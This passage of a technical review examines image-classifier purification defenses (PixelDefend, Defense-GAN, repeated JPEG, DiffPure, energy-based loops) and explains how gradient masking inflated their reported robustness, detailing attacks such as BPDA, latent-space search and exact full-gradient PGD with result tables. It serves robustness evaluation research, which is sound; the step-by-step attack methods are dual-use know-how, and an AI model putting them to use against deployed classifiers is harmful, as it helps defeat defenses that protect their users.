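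Hill and colleagues also measured the loop's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which tiny differences grow. It was slightly positive, which puts the loop just past the onset of chaos. They argue that this protects the defense because a chaotic transformation yields no informative attack gradients. But this is gradient masking, and it does not establish that adversarial examples are rare. The defense classifies by an average over many runs, and that average may change smoothly with the image even if each run is chaotic. An attacker who could estimate the average's slope might do much better.

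A comparison with two earlier energy-based defenses supports this concern. The original tests of those defenses used attacks that backpropagated through the whole loop. Hill and colleagues instead attacked the classifier without the loop and then purified the resulting images. Their attack was as effective as the original ones or much more effective. An attack that ignores the defense should not beat one that takes it fully into account, so the gradients through the loop were probably misleading.

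### Neural ODEs with adaptive solvers

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) is a network that computes how fast its state should change, while a numerical solver moves the state forward in steps. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) found such networks more robust than ordinary convolutional ones. On photographs of house numbers, the neural ODEs kept 30.9% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, compared with 5.4% for the convolutional networks.

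Yan and colleagues argue that two solutions of such an equation never meet, so the path of a slightly altered image stays between the paths of its neighbors. The path is confined this way only if the state is a single number, because in more dimensions paths can go around each other. Even then, the neighbors can move apart. The solutions of dz/dt = z never meet, but the distance between them grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

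Huang, Yu and colleagues designed a more stable version in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020). Without its activation functions, it preserves all lengths exactly, so its singular values are all 1. They used it for every layer of a small network (SONet) or only for the first (SOBlock), without adversarial training. The table compares the accuracy of these networks on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 0.031, with that of an adversarially trained ordinary network. The CW attack follows the gradient of a difference between scores, while SPSA needs no gradient because it estimates slopes from the loss at randomly altered images.

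| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

SPSA was much weaker than PGD against the adversarially trained network, as expected of an attack with less information. But it was far stronger than PGD against SOBlock, so most of the robustness SOBlock showed under PGD was not real.

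Huang, Yu and colleagues attribute the wrong gradients to solvers that adapt their step sizes to keep the estimated error below a tolerance. In a larger network, SOBlocks with either of two fixed-step solvers fell to 0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, whereas those with adaptive solvers kept between 58% and 71%. Adaptive step sizes depend on the image. In one attack on an ordinary neural ODE, for example, the first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 of the total time. So if backpropagation treats the step sizes as constants, it misses part of the derivative.

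This is probably not the whole explanation. CW also backpropagates through the adaptive solver, and it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%. The gradient was evidently useful with a different loss, which suggests that cross-entropy had saturated. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter for the solver with the highest accuracy under PGD lowered that accuracy only from 71.20% to 63.87%. The solvers were also compared on separately trained networks, which may differ in their logit margins. A vanishing product of Jacobians is an unlikely cause, since the solver needed only two to four steps in the cases where Huang, Yu and colleagues list the step counts.

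The illusion has persisted. Gradient masking is a reason to doubt that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust, but *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (Pandey, Chasmai and colleagues, 2022) cites it as an alternative theory of why they are.

### Numerical checks

The easiest check is to replace cross-entropy with the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. The derivatives with respect to these two scores are always 1 and −1, however confident the network is. This fixes small gradients caused by a saturated softmax, but not those that arise inside the loop. The new loss ignores all other classes, which can make the attack slightly weaker, so it is worth running both losses. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one adversarially trained network kept 48.66% accuracy under attack with a loss of this kind and 47.69% with cross-entropy.

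Rescaling during backpropagation prevents underflow inside the loop. Starting with u = g and s = 0, the attacker repeats three operations at each step, from the last to the first:

1. Replace u with Jₖᵀu.
2. Add log ‖u‖ to s.
3. Divide u by its length.

At the end, u is the gradient's direction, and the gradient itself is eˢu. PGD needs only u. In the tanh loop, the derivative after a thousand steps is about 10⁻¹⁵¹⁰, far below the range of double precision, but u still has the correct sign. With input injection, the attacker must also divide the running sum of image terms by the same lengths, or the terms will have the wrong relative weights.

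Rescaling cannot recover a weak direction lost to rounding or a gradient that is exactly zero. For example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh to 1 for any input above about 9, and the usual derivative formula, 1 − tanh², then gives zero. Double precision raises this threshold to about 19. It also preserves directions up to about 10¹⁶ times weaker than the strongest, compared with about 10⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic. The attacker should run both the forward and backward passes in double precision, then test the resulting images on the defense at its normal precision.

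Double precision can help detect chaos, although it does not make a chaotic gradient useful, as the robot experiment showed. If a loop doubles differences at each step, rounding errors alone make a 32-bit run and a 64-bit run with the same random noise end in unrelated states after about 24 steps. In a contractive loop, the two runs stay close.

Finite differences test whether the gradient predicts what the defense actually does. For a direction v and a small number h, the quantity

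( L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ) / 2h

should nearly equal the gradient's component along v. If the defense is random, both evaluations must use the same random numbers. A mismatch at small h can expose a solver that has not converged or a derivative with a missing term. But for a loss of about 1 and h = 0.01, rounding hides any derivative below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision. A vanishing gradient is far smaller, so the attacker has to check each step of the loop separately, comparing the change in T's output with the change its Jacobian predicts.

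A larger h tests whether the gradient is useful over the distances an attack covers. In the tanh loop, h = 0.06 around x = 0.05 gives a slope of 16.6 for the final state, while the derivative after 20 steps is about 10⁻²⁵. This gap shows that another basin is nearby. In an image with thousands of pixels, however, a few random directions will usually miss the edge of the basin, so agreement between the slope and the derivative along those directions does not rule out adversarial examples.

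## What happened when projection defenses were attacked by other routes

An adversarial image proves that a defense fails on that image, no matter how the attacker found it. An attacker who gets a useless gradient from a projection loop can therefore search another way and test the results on the real defense. Researchers did this against PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and repeated JPEG compression. Each time, they found adversarial images that attacks through the whole loop had missed.

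### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in regions where natural images are very rare. They tested this with PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to every image by predicting each color value from the values before it. Adversarial images received systematically lower probabilities than clean ones, although the model had not been trained on any. Moving an image to a more probable one nearby should therefore undo the attack.

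Finding the most probable image nearby takes too much computation, so PixelDefend goes through the image once, one value at a time. It uses PixelCNN to replace each value with the most probable one within 16 color levels of the original, given the values already repaired. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 steps. At a perturbation size of 8/255, PixelDefend raised a classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. But the attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for PixelDefend.

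Song and colleagues had three reasons to expect that an attack on the whole system would do little better. When they unrolled the purifier and ran an iterative attack through it, the gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computation for 100 images the attack returned the original images unchanged. PixelCNN's probabilities also vary so irregularly between similar images that a standard optimizer searching for more probable images often ended at less probable ones than it started from. They had also trained PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so a change that makes an image more probable should rarely also mislead the classifier. They published their code and invited attacks.

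The unchanged images suggest that the gradient was exactly zero. The attack moved every color value by one level according to the sign of its derivative, so even a tiny derivative would normally have changed the image. A long product can underflow to zero, but the real purifier's derivative is already zero after one step, because it picks the most probable whole number, which usually stays the same when its inputs change slightly. The argument about separate training is weaker than it looks, because an attacker doesn't have to make the image more probable and only needs a harmful part of the perturbation to survive the purifier.

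Athalye and colleagues avoided the unrolled loop by using BPDA. They ran the purifier forward, computed the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applied that gradient to the input as if the purifier had returned the input unchanged. Accuracy fell to 9%. They used a newer version of PixelCNN, so the defense they attacked was not exactly the original. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

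### Why the identity can replace a projection

Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. Rounding to the nearest hundredth, for example, changes a number by at most 0.005, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. So even if a purifier g returns an output close to its input (g(x) ≈ x), replacing its derivative with 1, the derivative of the identity function, may be inaccurate.

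The identity is useful here because it describes what happens over the distance an attack covers. If g never moves a value by more than e, an attacker who changes the value by d changes the output by between d − 2e and d + 2e. Rounding to hundredths moves a value by at most 0.005, so when d = 0.03 the output changes by 0.02 to 0.04. The average slope over this distance is near 1, even though the slope at almost every point is zero.

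This argument does not cover PixelDefend, which may move each value by 16 levels, while the attacker may move it by only 8. The output is then only guaranteed to shift by between −24 and 40 levels, so it could move in either direction.

Projection onto a flat surface shows how the identity can still work when the purifier removes most of the perturbation. The correct input gradient is Pg, where g now stands for the classifier's gradient and P for the projection. A small step s · g in the identity's direction changes the loss by

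s · gᵀPg = s · ‖Pg‖²

which is never negative. The off-manifold part of the step is wasted, but the on-manifold part raises the loss. In the earlier example of a 100-dimensional surface among 3,072 color values, a random g raises the loss only about 18% as fast as the best direction of the same length. The attack is inefficient but not misdirected, so BPDA can succeed while still overstating the defense's robust accuracy. The calculation assumes a raw gradient step; taking only the sign can spoil the guarantee.

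The forward pass must still use the real purifier. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, because the attack then optimizes images against the stand-in instead of the real purifier.

### Defense-GAN and its long search

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. For each input x, the defense typically runs 200 steps of gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖² from ten random starting codes, then classifies the closest generated image. A generator that has learned the distribution of natural images should reproduce a clean image almost exactly, but nothing in its training teaches it to reproduce adversarial noise. A white-box attacker also has to backpropagate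 through the entire search, which takes more computation with every step.

The results on handwritten digits (MNIST) seemed to support this. Under the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation size of 0.3, one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy with 200 search steps and 94.7% with 25. The same classifier had 19.1% accuracy with MagNet, an earlier defense that cleans images in a single pass through an autoencoder. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that a longer search makes the defense much more robust against such attacks.

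Other results in the same paper fit masking better. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 91% and 93%, so an attacker who knew less did more damage. In a test with another classifier, accuracy on transferred images rose from 79.6% with 25 search steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce some of the adversarial noise.

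Athalye and colleagues also point out that one of the original white-box attacks fooled the strongest model on fewer than 5% of images, even though the attack had no limit on the perturbation. They concluded that unrolling the search breaks the gradients.

Contraction alone is a poor explanation for this. The search uses x at every step, like the consistency-model search described earlier, so its gradient need not vanish. If the search converges and the generator is roughly linear nearby, the derivative of the final image with respect to x is the projection P onto the directions in which the generator can change that image, and the input gradient approaches Pg. Likelier causes are that the search stops before converging and that the choice among ten starting codes can switch abruptly when x changes.

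### Searching among the generator's own outputs

Athalye and colleagues removed the search from the attack by a change of variable. The idea is to find a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. An attacker who considers only images of the form h(z) can then ignore the purifier. For a perfect version of Defense-GAN, the generator itself is such a function, since the nearest generated image to a generated image is that image. The attack minimizes

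‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier makes a mistake and c sets the balance between the two goals. It starts from the code whose image is closest to x and takes 50,000 steps. Each step backpropagates through the generator once, so no long product arises.

The attack always succeeded, so adversarial examples exist on the generator's surface and would defeat a perfect projection. On average, they were about 46% farther from x than the examples that fool the undefended classifier, at a Euclidean distance of roughly 2.1 compared with 1.45. A perfect projection might therefore offer some protection, but the gain could be smaller than 46%, because an image off the surface might lie closer to x and still project to a misclassified image on it.

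These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search does not reproduce a generated image exactly, and the slightly different image it returns often gets the right label. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity, as they had against PixelDefend, and reduced accuracy to 55% at a perturbation length of about 4.0.

### The remaining 55%

In 2018, the remaining accuracy could mean either that the imperfect search protected about half of the images at this distance or that BPDA was too crude to find the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues had already shown that the defense fails in principle, so any protection had to come from the imprecision of the search.

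In a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues again searched among the generator's outputs, but looked for images that remain misclassified after small random changes. At every step, they added 100 different noise vectors to G(z) and summed the classifier's loss over them. The resulting images lie well inside a misclassified region, so the defense's own search still ends in that region when it misses its target slightly.

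They tested two settings of the defense at the same perturbation length of 4.0:

| Defense-GAN search | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under the noise-averaged attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 55% | 3% |
| 200 steps, 10 starts (original settings) | not reported | 5% |

The shorter search gives more variable results, so Jalal and colleagues needed stronger noise to defeat it and tried several noise levels. Almost all of the 55% reflected the weakness of BPDA. However, the perturbation of 4.0 is large compared with the limit of 1.5 that they used in their own adversarial training on MNIST, and the result at 4.0 doesn't determine how much protection Defense-GAN offers at 1.5.

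Simpler attacks on photographs of faces also failed because the search was imprecise. Jalal and colleagues found pairs of similar generated faces that a gender classifier labeled differently, but both faces in every pair received the same label after passing through the full defense. They did not report a noise-averaged attack for this case. *MAD-VAE* (2020) applied a latent-space attack of this type to defenses that replace the search with a single pass through an encoder. The paper's new variants were designed to be more robust but did slightly worse than the plain version.

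### Fifty rounds of JPEG

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which may include an adversarial perturbation. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* that compressing and decompressing an image several times makes this defense considerably stronger. They backpropagated through every round, expecting this to give the strongest attack.

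Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, a follow-up by the same group, tested that expectation. They attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using PGD at 8/255. Their default attack takes ten steps of 2/255 from a random start. They varied the number of JPEG rounds in the attack separately from the number in the defense. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for three lengths of the defense:

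| Rounds in the attack's gradient | Defense with 50 rounds | Defense with 10 rounds | Defense with 1 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.92% | 69.94% | 71.54% |
| 1 | 7.10% | 7.02% | 5.50% |
| 5 | 43.56% | 43.20% | – |
| 10 | 58.76% | 58.94% | – |
| 25 | 65.74% | 65.90% | 68.14% |
| 50 | 67.92% | – | – |

The 50-round defense is the same in every row, so its measured robust accuracy falls from 67.92% to 7.10% only because the attack changes. The length of the defense hardly matters. When the attack uses gradients through a single round, fifty rounds of compression keep only 1.6 percentage points more accuracy than one round.

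Attacks using gradients through 25 rounds of JPEG failed even against much shorter defenses. Accuracy was 68.14% with a single round of JPEG. With no JPEG, it was 78.94%, compared with 80.64% on unaltered images. An ordinary classifier has almost no resistance to a competent attack at 8/255, so these gradients were nearly useless. They were even less useful than gradients that ignored JPEG, which in another of the group's tests reduced a single-round defense's accuracy from 70.30% to 60.76%.

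### Vanishing product or rounding?

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by a set of frequency coefficients. It divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and reverses the process to recover an image. The rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so real JPEG can destroy a gradient without being repeated. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports a gradient of exactly zero at every pixel after one pass. When the backward pass treated the rounding as the identity, the gradient was nonzero at every pixel.

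Räber and colleagues instead used a smooth approximation by Shin and Song. As *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) describes it, this replaces the rounding of a number u with

round(u) + (u − round(u))³

The slope of this function is 3(u − round(u))², which is 0.75 halfway between two whole numbers and zero at a whole number. One round moves every coefficient toward a whole number, where the next round has a much smaller slope. A coefficient that starts 0.4 above a whole number ends up 0.064 above it after one round and 0.00026 above it after two. If nothing else changes the coefficient, its derivative shrinks as follows:

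| Rounds | Derivative with respect to the starting value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.0059 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 5 | about 10⁻⁹⁴ |

This is much faster than the decline in a loop with a fixed contraction factor, because the factors themselves shrink with each round. In 32-bit arithmetic the derivative is zero after five rounds, whatever the starting value. But in the experiment, attacks using gradients through five rounds still lowered accuracy by 26 points, and attacks using gradients through ten rounds lowered it by 11, so something must keep moving coefficients away from whole numbers between rounds. Plausible causes are the clipping of color values to their allowed range and the lower resolution at which JPEG usually stores color.

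So a vanishing product probably explains why the attack weakens with each added round, but the shrinking factors come from the smooth approximation the attacker chose. If the backward pass gave the rounding a slope of 1 instead, the rounding would not shrink the gradient, however many rounds were used. The experiment therefore clearly demonstrates masking, but it is weaker evidence about loops whose true derivatives are small and nonzero.

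### When the substitute gradient is weaker

A successful attack by another route proves that the earlier gradient attack missed an adversarial example. It does not show why the gradient failed or whether the defense helps at smaller distances. A failed attack proves nothing about robustness, as the 55% for Defense-GAN illustrates. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

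Räber and colleagues tested single-pass compression with JPEG and five learned compressors. Their tests show how much the result can depend on the choice of substitute. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255 for JPEG and three of the learned compressors. Two of these three, HiFiC and CRDR, fill in realistic detail that compression has removed. The last column uses BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor. That attack took 100 steps, while the others in the table took ten by default.

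| Compressor | Unaltered images | Gradient ignoring the compressor | Gradient through the compressor | BPDA with the identity | BPDA with an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 60.76 | 5.19 | 10.01 | 0.24 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 27.16 | 78.72 | 3.18 | 0.02 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 56.84 | 6.65 | 32.19 | 7.98 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 57.36 | 23.92 | 50.77 | 26.64 |

Hyperprior appeared perfectly robust to an attack through its own gradient, and replacing that gradient with random noise made almost no difference. Both versions of BPDA broke it, so its gradient was severely masked even though it has no loop. For HiFiC and CRDR, the attack through their own gradients was stronger than BPDA. BPDA with the identity left CRDR with more than twice the robust accuracy that the attack through its own gradient did, so using it alone would have overstated CRDR's robustness. The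 identity is probably a poor substitute because these compressors add detail that was not in the input.

Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstruction makes CRDR more robust and that masking does not explain its advantage over less realistic compressors. Its advantage persists in longer attacks, but its accuracy on a sample of 5,000 images fell from 24.36% after ten steps to 10.86% after 50 and 6.46% after 400.

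A substitute gradient can also fail completely where the loop's own gradient works. Against a diffusion purifier at 8/255, BPDA with an imitation network left accuracy at 69%, about the same as on unaltered images. Averaged gradients through all nine denoising steps reduced it to roughly 20%.

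## How much diffusion and energy-based purification really contracts

The diffusion purifier that resisted BPDA but not attacks using its own gradient takes only nine steps. The usual version takes about a hundred, and the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues takes 1,500. The real loops contract much less than they would if every step shrank every change by 10%, which would reduce the input gradient to about 0.00003 of its length after a hundred steps and to about 10⁻⁶⁹ after 1,500.

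### A purification run

DiffPure, the method that *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced, combines an ordinary classifier with a diffusion model trained on natural images. It first mixes the image x with random noise ε:

√α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 color levels, five times the attacker's usual limit. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 steps. At each step, it estimates the noise in the current image, subtracts a small part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. The classifier labels the final image.

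"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, proves that adding noise makes the distribution of adversarial images more similar to that of clean images. This does not guarantee that any particular image gets its correct label back. The paper also derives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but this bound is never smaller than the adversarial perturbation.

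Purification moves attacked images farther from the clean originals. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and measured Euclidean distances to the originals. The average distance was 1.08 before purification, 8.98 after noise was added, and 3.65 after purification. Greater similarity between the collections of purified and clean images did not correspond to greater robustness. As purification became stronger in one version of the purifier, a standard measure of the difference between the two collections rose from 0.150 to 0.201, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

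### Fixed noise and fresh noise

The distance of 3.65 comes almost entirely from the purifier's noise. Liu and Wei added random perturbations of up to 8/255 to a clean image, which put the altered images at an average distance of 1.004 from their center. When they purified all of these images with the same random numbers, the average distance shrank to 0.241. When they purified the same clean image repeatedly with fresh random numbers, the results spread to an average distance of 3.282. The noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the perturbations did.

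With the noise fixed, the loop pulls neighboring images toward the purified version of the clean image, which Liu and Wei call the anchor point. This point changes with the noise. A derivative compares two inputs under the same noise, so the input gradient reflects the shrinking from 1.004 to 0.241, not the spread to 3.282.

The purifier's noise strongly affects how well attacks work. Liu and Wei ran PGD with gradients through the whole purifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the attack and the test used different noise, accuracy was 71.9%. Averaging each gradient over 15 noise draws lowered this to 59.3%. When the attack and the test shared the same noise, accuracy fell to 23.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, where they had only enough compute for BPDA, sharing the noise reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

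Attack perturbations computed for different noise draws are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A perturbation computed from averaged gradients had a similarity of only 0.17 with the one computed for the noise used in the test.

Liu and Wei explain the effect on accuracy with a simple geometric model. In this model, a perturbation near an image fools the classifier if it reaches far enough along one adversarial direction, regardless of its other components. The successful perturbations of a given length therefore form a cap on a sphere around the image. To test this, they rotated perturbations of the bare classifier from a random direction toward the adversarial one, and accuracy usually dropped abruptly at some angle. For the full purifier, attacks closer to the fixed-noise direction were also more successful.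 But no attack that lacked the test noise had a similarity to that direction above 0.2, so the evidence for this comes mostly from weakly aligned attacks.

### From compression rate to robust accuracy

Let f be the purifier with its noise fixed. Its compression rate for a perturbation η is

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Liu and Wei average this over small random perturbations, which requires no gradients. They compare three ways of running the same diffusion model. DDPM adds noise at the start and during denoising, DDIM adds it only at the start, and the reverse-only version skips the initial noise but adds some during denoising. The table gives their compression rates and the accuracy that remains under a PGD attack when the attacker knows the noise. Runs with more steps also start at a higher noise level.

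| Denoising steps | Rate: DDIM | Rate: DDPM | Rate: reverse-only | Accuracy: DDIM | Accuracy: DDPM | Accuracy: reverse-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.461 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.499 | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.299 | 0.248 | 2.2% | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.281 | 0.231 | 0.195 | 10.9% | 23.7% | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.241 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 15.6% | 35.3% | 43.0% |

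Halving the perturbation barely helps (top row) because the classifier behind the purifier has so little resistance of its own. Accuracy becomes substantial only when the rate approaches 0.2, and all three versions follow roughly the same S-shaped curve.

The curve comes from the classifier. For each test image, Liu and Wei searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without a purifier. A purifier with a rate of 0.231 shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to about 1.8/255, so it should protect images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than that. The share of such images is the predicted robust accuracy. Apart from images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, the smallest perturbations follow a bell curve, so the predicted accuracy rises steeply once the shrunken perturbation is smaller than most of them.

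Liu and Wei made this prediction twice for each version with 100 steps, once with perturbations of the clean images and once with perturbations of the anchor points, which the classifier actually receives:

| Version | Predicted from clean images | Predicted from anchor points | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 27.8% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 45.3% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

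The prediction is very good for DDIM but six points too high for the reverse-only version, even with anchor points. Small errors in the rate matter because the curve is steep; lowering the rate from 0.231 to 0.195 raises the prediction by 15 points. The rate is also an average over random directions, whereas an attacker can look for directions that shrink less, which would explain why the two larger errors are both optimistic.

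The method may be less accurate on ImageNet. Liu and Wei predict 42.2% accuracy under attack for a DDPM purifier with a rate of 0.147, and leave the test to future work. But their own BPDA attack with shared noise had already reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy to 29.5%, and an exact gradient might well have lowered it further. The two purifiers had different accuracy on unaltered images (73.6% and 68.5%), so their settings may not have been identical.

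The CIFAR-10 comparison is also a check on the attack, because the predictions use gradients of only the bare classifier, not the loop. If the gradients through 100 denoising steps had been useless, accuracy under PGD would have been much higher than predicted. It was about the same or lower, which is good evidence that gradient masking was not a major problem once the attacker knew the noise.

### Which changes survive

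Liu and Wei trace the contraction to the score, the direction in which the probability density of images rises fastest. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution and each step moves the image a small amount h along the score. In a direction where the data have variance σ², the step multiplies a change by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.001, each step multiplies a change by 0.999 in a direction with variance 1 and by 0.9 in a direction with variance 0.01. After a hundred steps, 90% of a change in the high-variance direction remains, but only 0.003% of one in the low-variance direction. The high-variance directions correspond to changes along the set of natural images.

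If only 40 of 3,072 directions have high variance, a random perturbation has about 11% of its length in them. The first step therefore shrinks the perturbation by nearly 10%. Later steps shrink what is left by only about 0.1%, because the low-variance part is gone by then. Liu and Wei observed the same slowdown when they followed a random perturbation through a real diffusion model, although the details differed from the Gaussian case.

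In the real model, a denoising step multiplies a change by κ(1 − γλ), where κ is slightly above 1, γ is small, and λ measures how strongly the model's noise estimate responds to the change. If the model treats the change as noise, λ is large and the step shrinks it. If the model treats it as part of the image, λ is close to zero and the change grows by a factor of κ. This growth offsets the slight shrinking that occurs when DiffPure multiplies the image by √α at the start, so nearly all of the contraction happens during denoising.

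This explains how a purifier can remove most of a random perturbation and still let through changes that an attacker can use. But Liu and Wei define on-manifold directions as those with a small λ, so on-manifold changes survive partly by definition. It doesn't follow from this definition that natural images actually vary in these directions.

### Exact gradients through every step

The original evaluation of DiffPure reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Storing every intermediate result of the loop would have taken too much memory, so the designers used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backward. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this method because its estimate depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. According to Liu and Wei, that study measured about 46.84% robust accuracy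 with full gradients. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% in a separate test.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, extended exact differentiation to energy-based purification. Hill had helped design the energy-based defense they tested. They recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which reduced memory use enough to make exact gradients practical. Their PGD attack took 100 steps on each of 510 CIFAR-10 images and averaged every gradient over 20 noise draws. They then tested the finished adversarial images separately, using either a single purification run or the average of 50 runs.

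| Purifier | Unaltered images, one run | Exact gradient, one run | Exact gradient, 50 runs | BPDA, one run | BPDA, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 88.82% | 43.53% | 41.76% | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| DDPM | 82.55% | 41.56% | 35.48% | 70.98% | 76.47% |
| Energy-based | 75.88% | 8.43% | 6.08% | 44.14% | 49.80% |

A version of PGD with an adaptive step size gave similar robust accuracy in single runs: 45.69% for DiffPure, 40.20% for DDPM and 7.84% for the energy-based purifier. With 510 images, differences of two or three points between attacks could easily be due to chance. On ImageNet, exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy with one of the classifiers from the 40.93% in the original evaluation to 22%, measured on only 100 images.

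Du and colleagues also repeated the adjoint attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack was 88.33%, only five points lower than on unaltered images. The original figure of 70.64% may have been lower partly because of how the tests counted successes. Some attack software counts an image as broken as soon as one random run misclassifies it, even if most later runs classify it correctly.

Averaging over 50 runs makes the more common outcome for an image even more likely. It therefore helped the defenses when attacks used BPDA, which usually failed, and hurt them when attacks used exact gradients, which usually succeeded.

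BPDA with the identity was far weaker than the exact gradient against all three purifiers. Against PixelDefend, the same substitute had worked where the gradient through the loop had failed. The likely reason for the difference is that most of the identity gradient's length lies in off-manifold directions, and denoising removes changes in those directions.

The result for the energy-based purifier has an important qualification. In the original defense, the network that computes the energy U used leaky ReLU activations, which consist of two straight pieces, so its energy function is made up of linear pieces. The Jacobian of one purification step is

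I − (τ²/2) · H

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. On a linear piece H is zero, so the Jacobian is the identity. The exact gradient passes through all 1,500 steps unchanged and is the same as the BPDA gradient. It has not shrunk and it is correct at the given point, but it misses the jumps in slope between pieces, which are what makes the loop contract or expand.

Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy network with a smooth activation, and the 6–8% accuracies are for this version. Under BPDA, the smooth purifier kept 49.80% accuracy and the original 53.5%, so the original probably has much the same weakness. Testing the original on adversarial images made against the smooth version would give more direct evidence.

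### Whether long purification gradients vanish

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients among the reasons why AutoAttack fails against diffusion purifiers. The compression rates suggest that vanishing is not the problem. A rate of 0.231 over 100 steps corresponds to an average factor of about 0.985 per step. Backpropagation through the purifier also shortens a classifier gradient that points in a random direction to about 23% of its length, because the average shrinkage in the forward and backward passes depends on the same sum of squared singular values of the purifier's Jacobian. That reduction is substantial, but PGD still works with gradients of that size, and 32-bit arithmetic can represent them.

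The rate also falls more slowly than it would with a constant contraction factor. A factor of 0.985 would reduce it to 0.11 after 150 steps, but Liu and Wei measured 0.201. This resembles the Gaussian denoising loop, whose product of factors levels off above zero.

Another test is to change the number of steps at a fixed noise level. If the gradient vanished in long loops, long loops would look much more robust than short ones, as they did with repeated JPEG compression. *ADBM* reports 45.83% robust accuracy for DDPM with 100 steps and 41.02% with ten. For DDIM, the figures are 41.21% and 41.02%. Part of the difference for DDPM comes from better images, since its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.77% with ten steps to 90.49% with 100.

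The evidence for the energy-based loop is less direct because it comes from the attack's success, not from a measured compression rate. Hill and colleagues had argued that slight chaos gave attackers no informative gradients, but an attack that averaged exact gradients through 1,500 steps broke the smooth version almost completely. These purifiers had high robust accuracy mainly because attackers used approximate gradients and could not predict the noise, not because the product of Jacobians vanished.

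### Why 23.7% and 43–46% are compatible

Liu and Wei's 23.7% and Du and colleagues' 43–46% are results against different attackers. Liu and Wei's attacker knows every random number the purifier will use, so it has to fool only one fixed function. Du and colleagues' attacker knows only the distribution of the noise and needs a perturbation that works for many draws.

Suppose that for each noise draw, a different 5% of the allowed perturbations fool the defense. An attacker who knows the draw can always choose one of them, but an attacker who doesn't know it succeeds only 5% of the time, unless some perturbations work for many draws. Knowing the noise can never hurt an attacker who searches perfectly, so accuracy should be lower when the attacker knows the noise, and it was.

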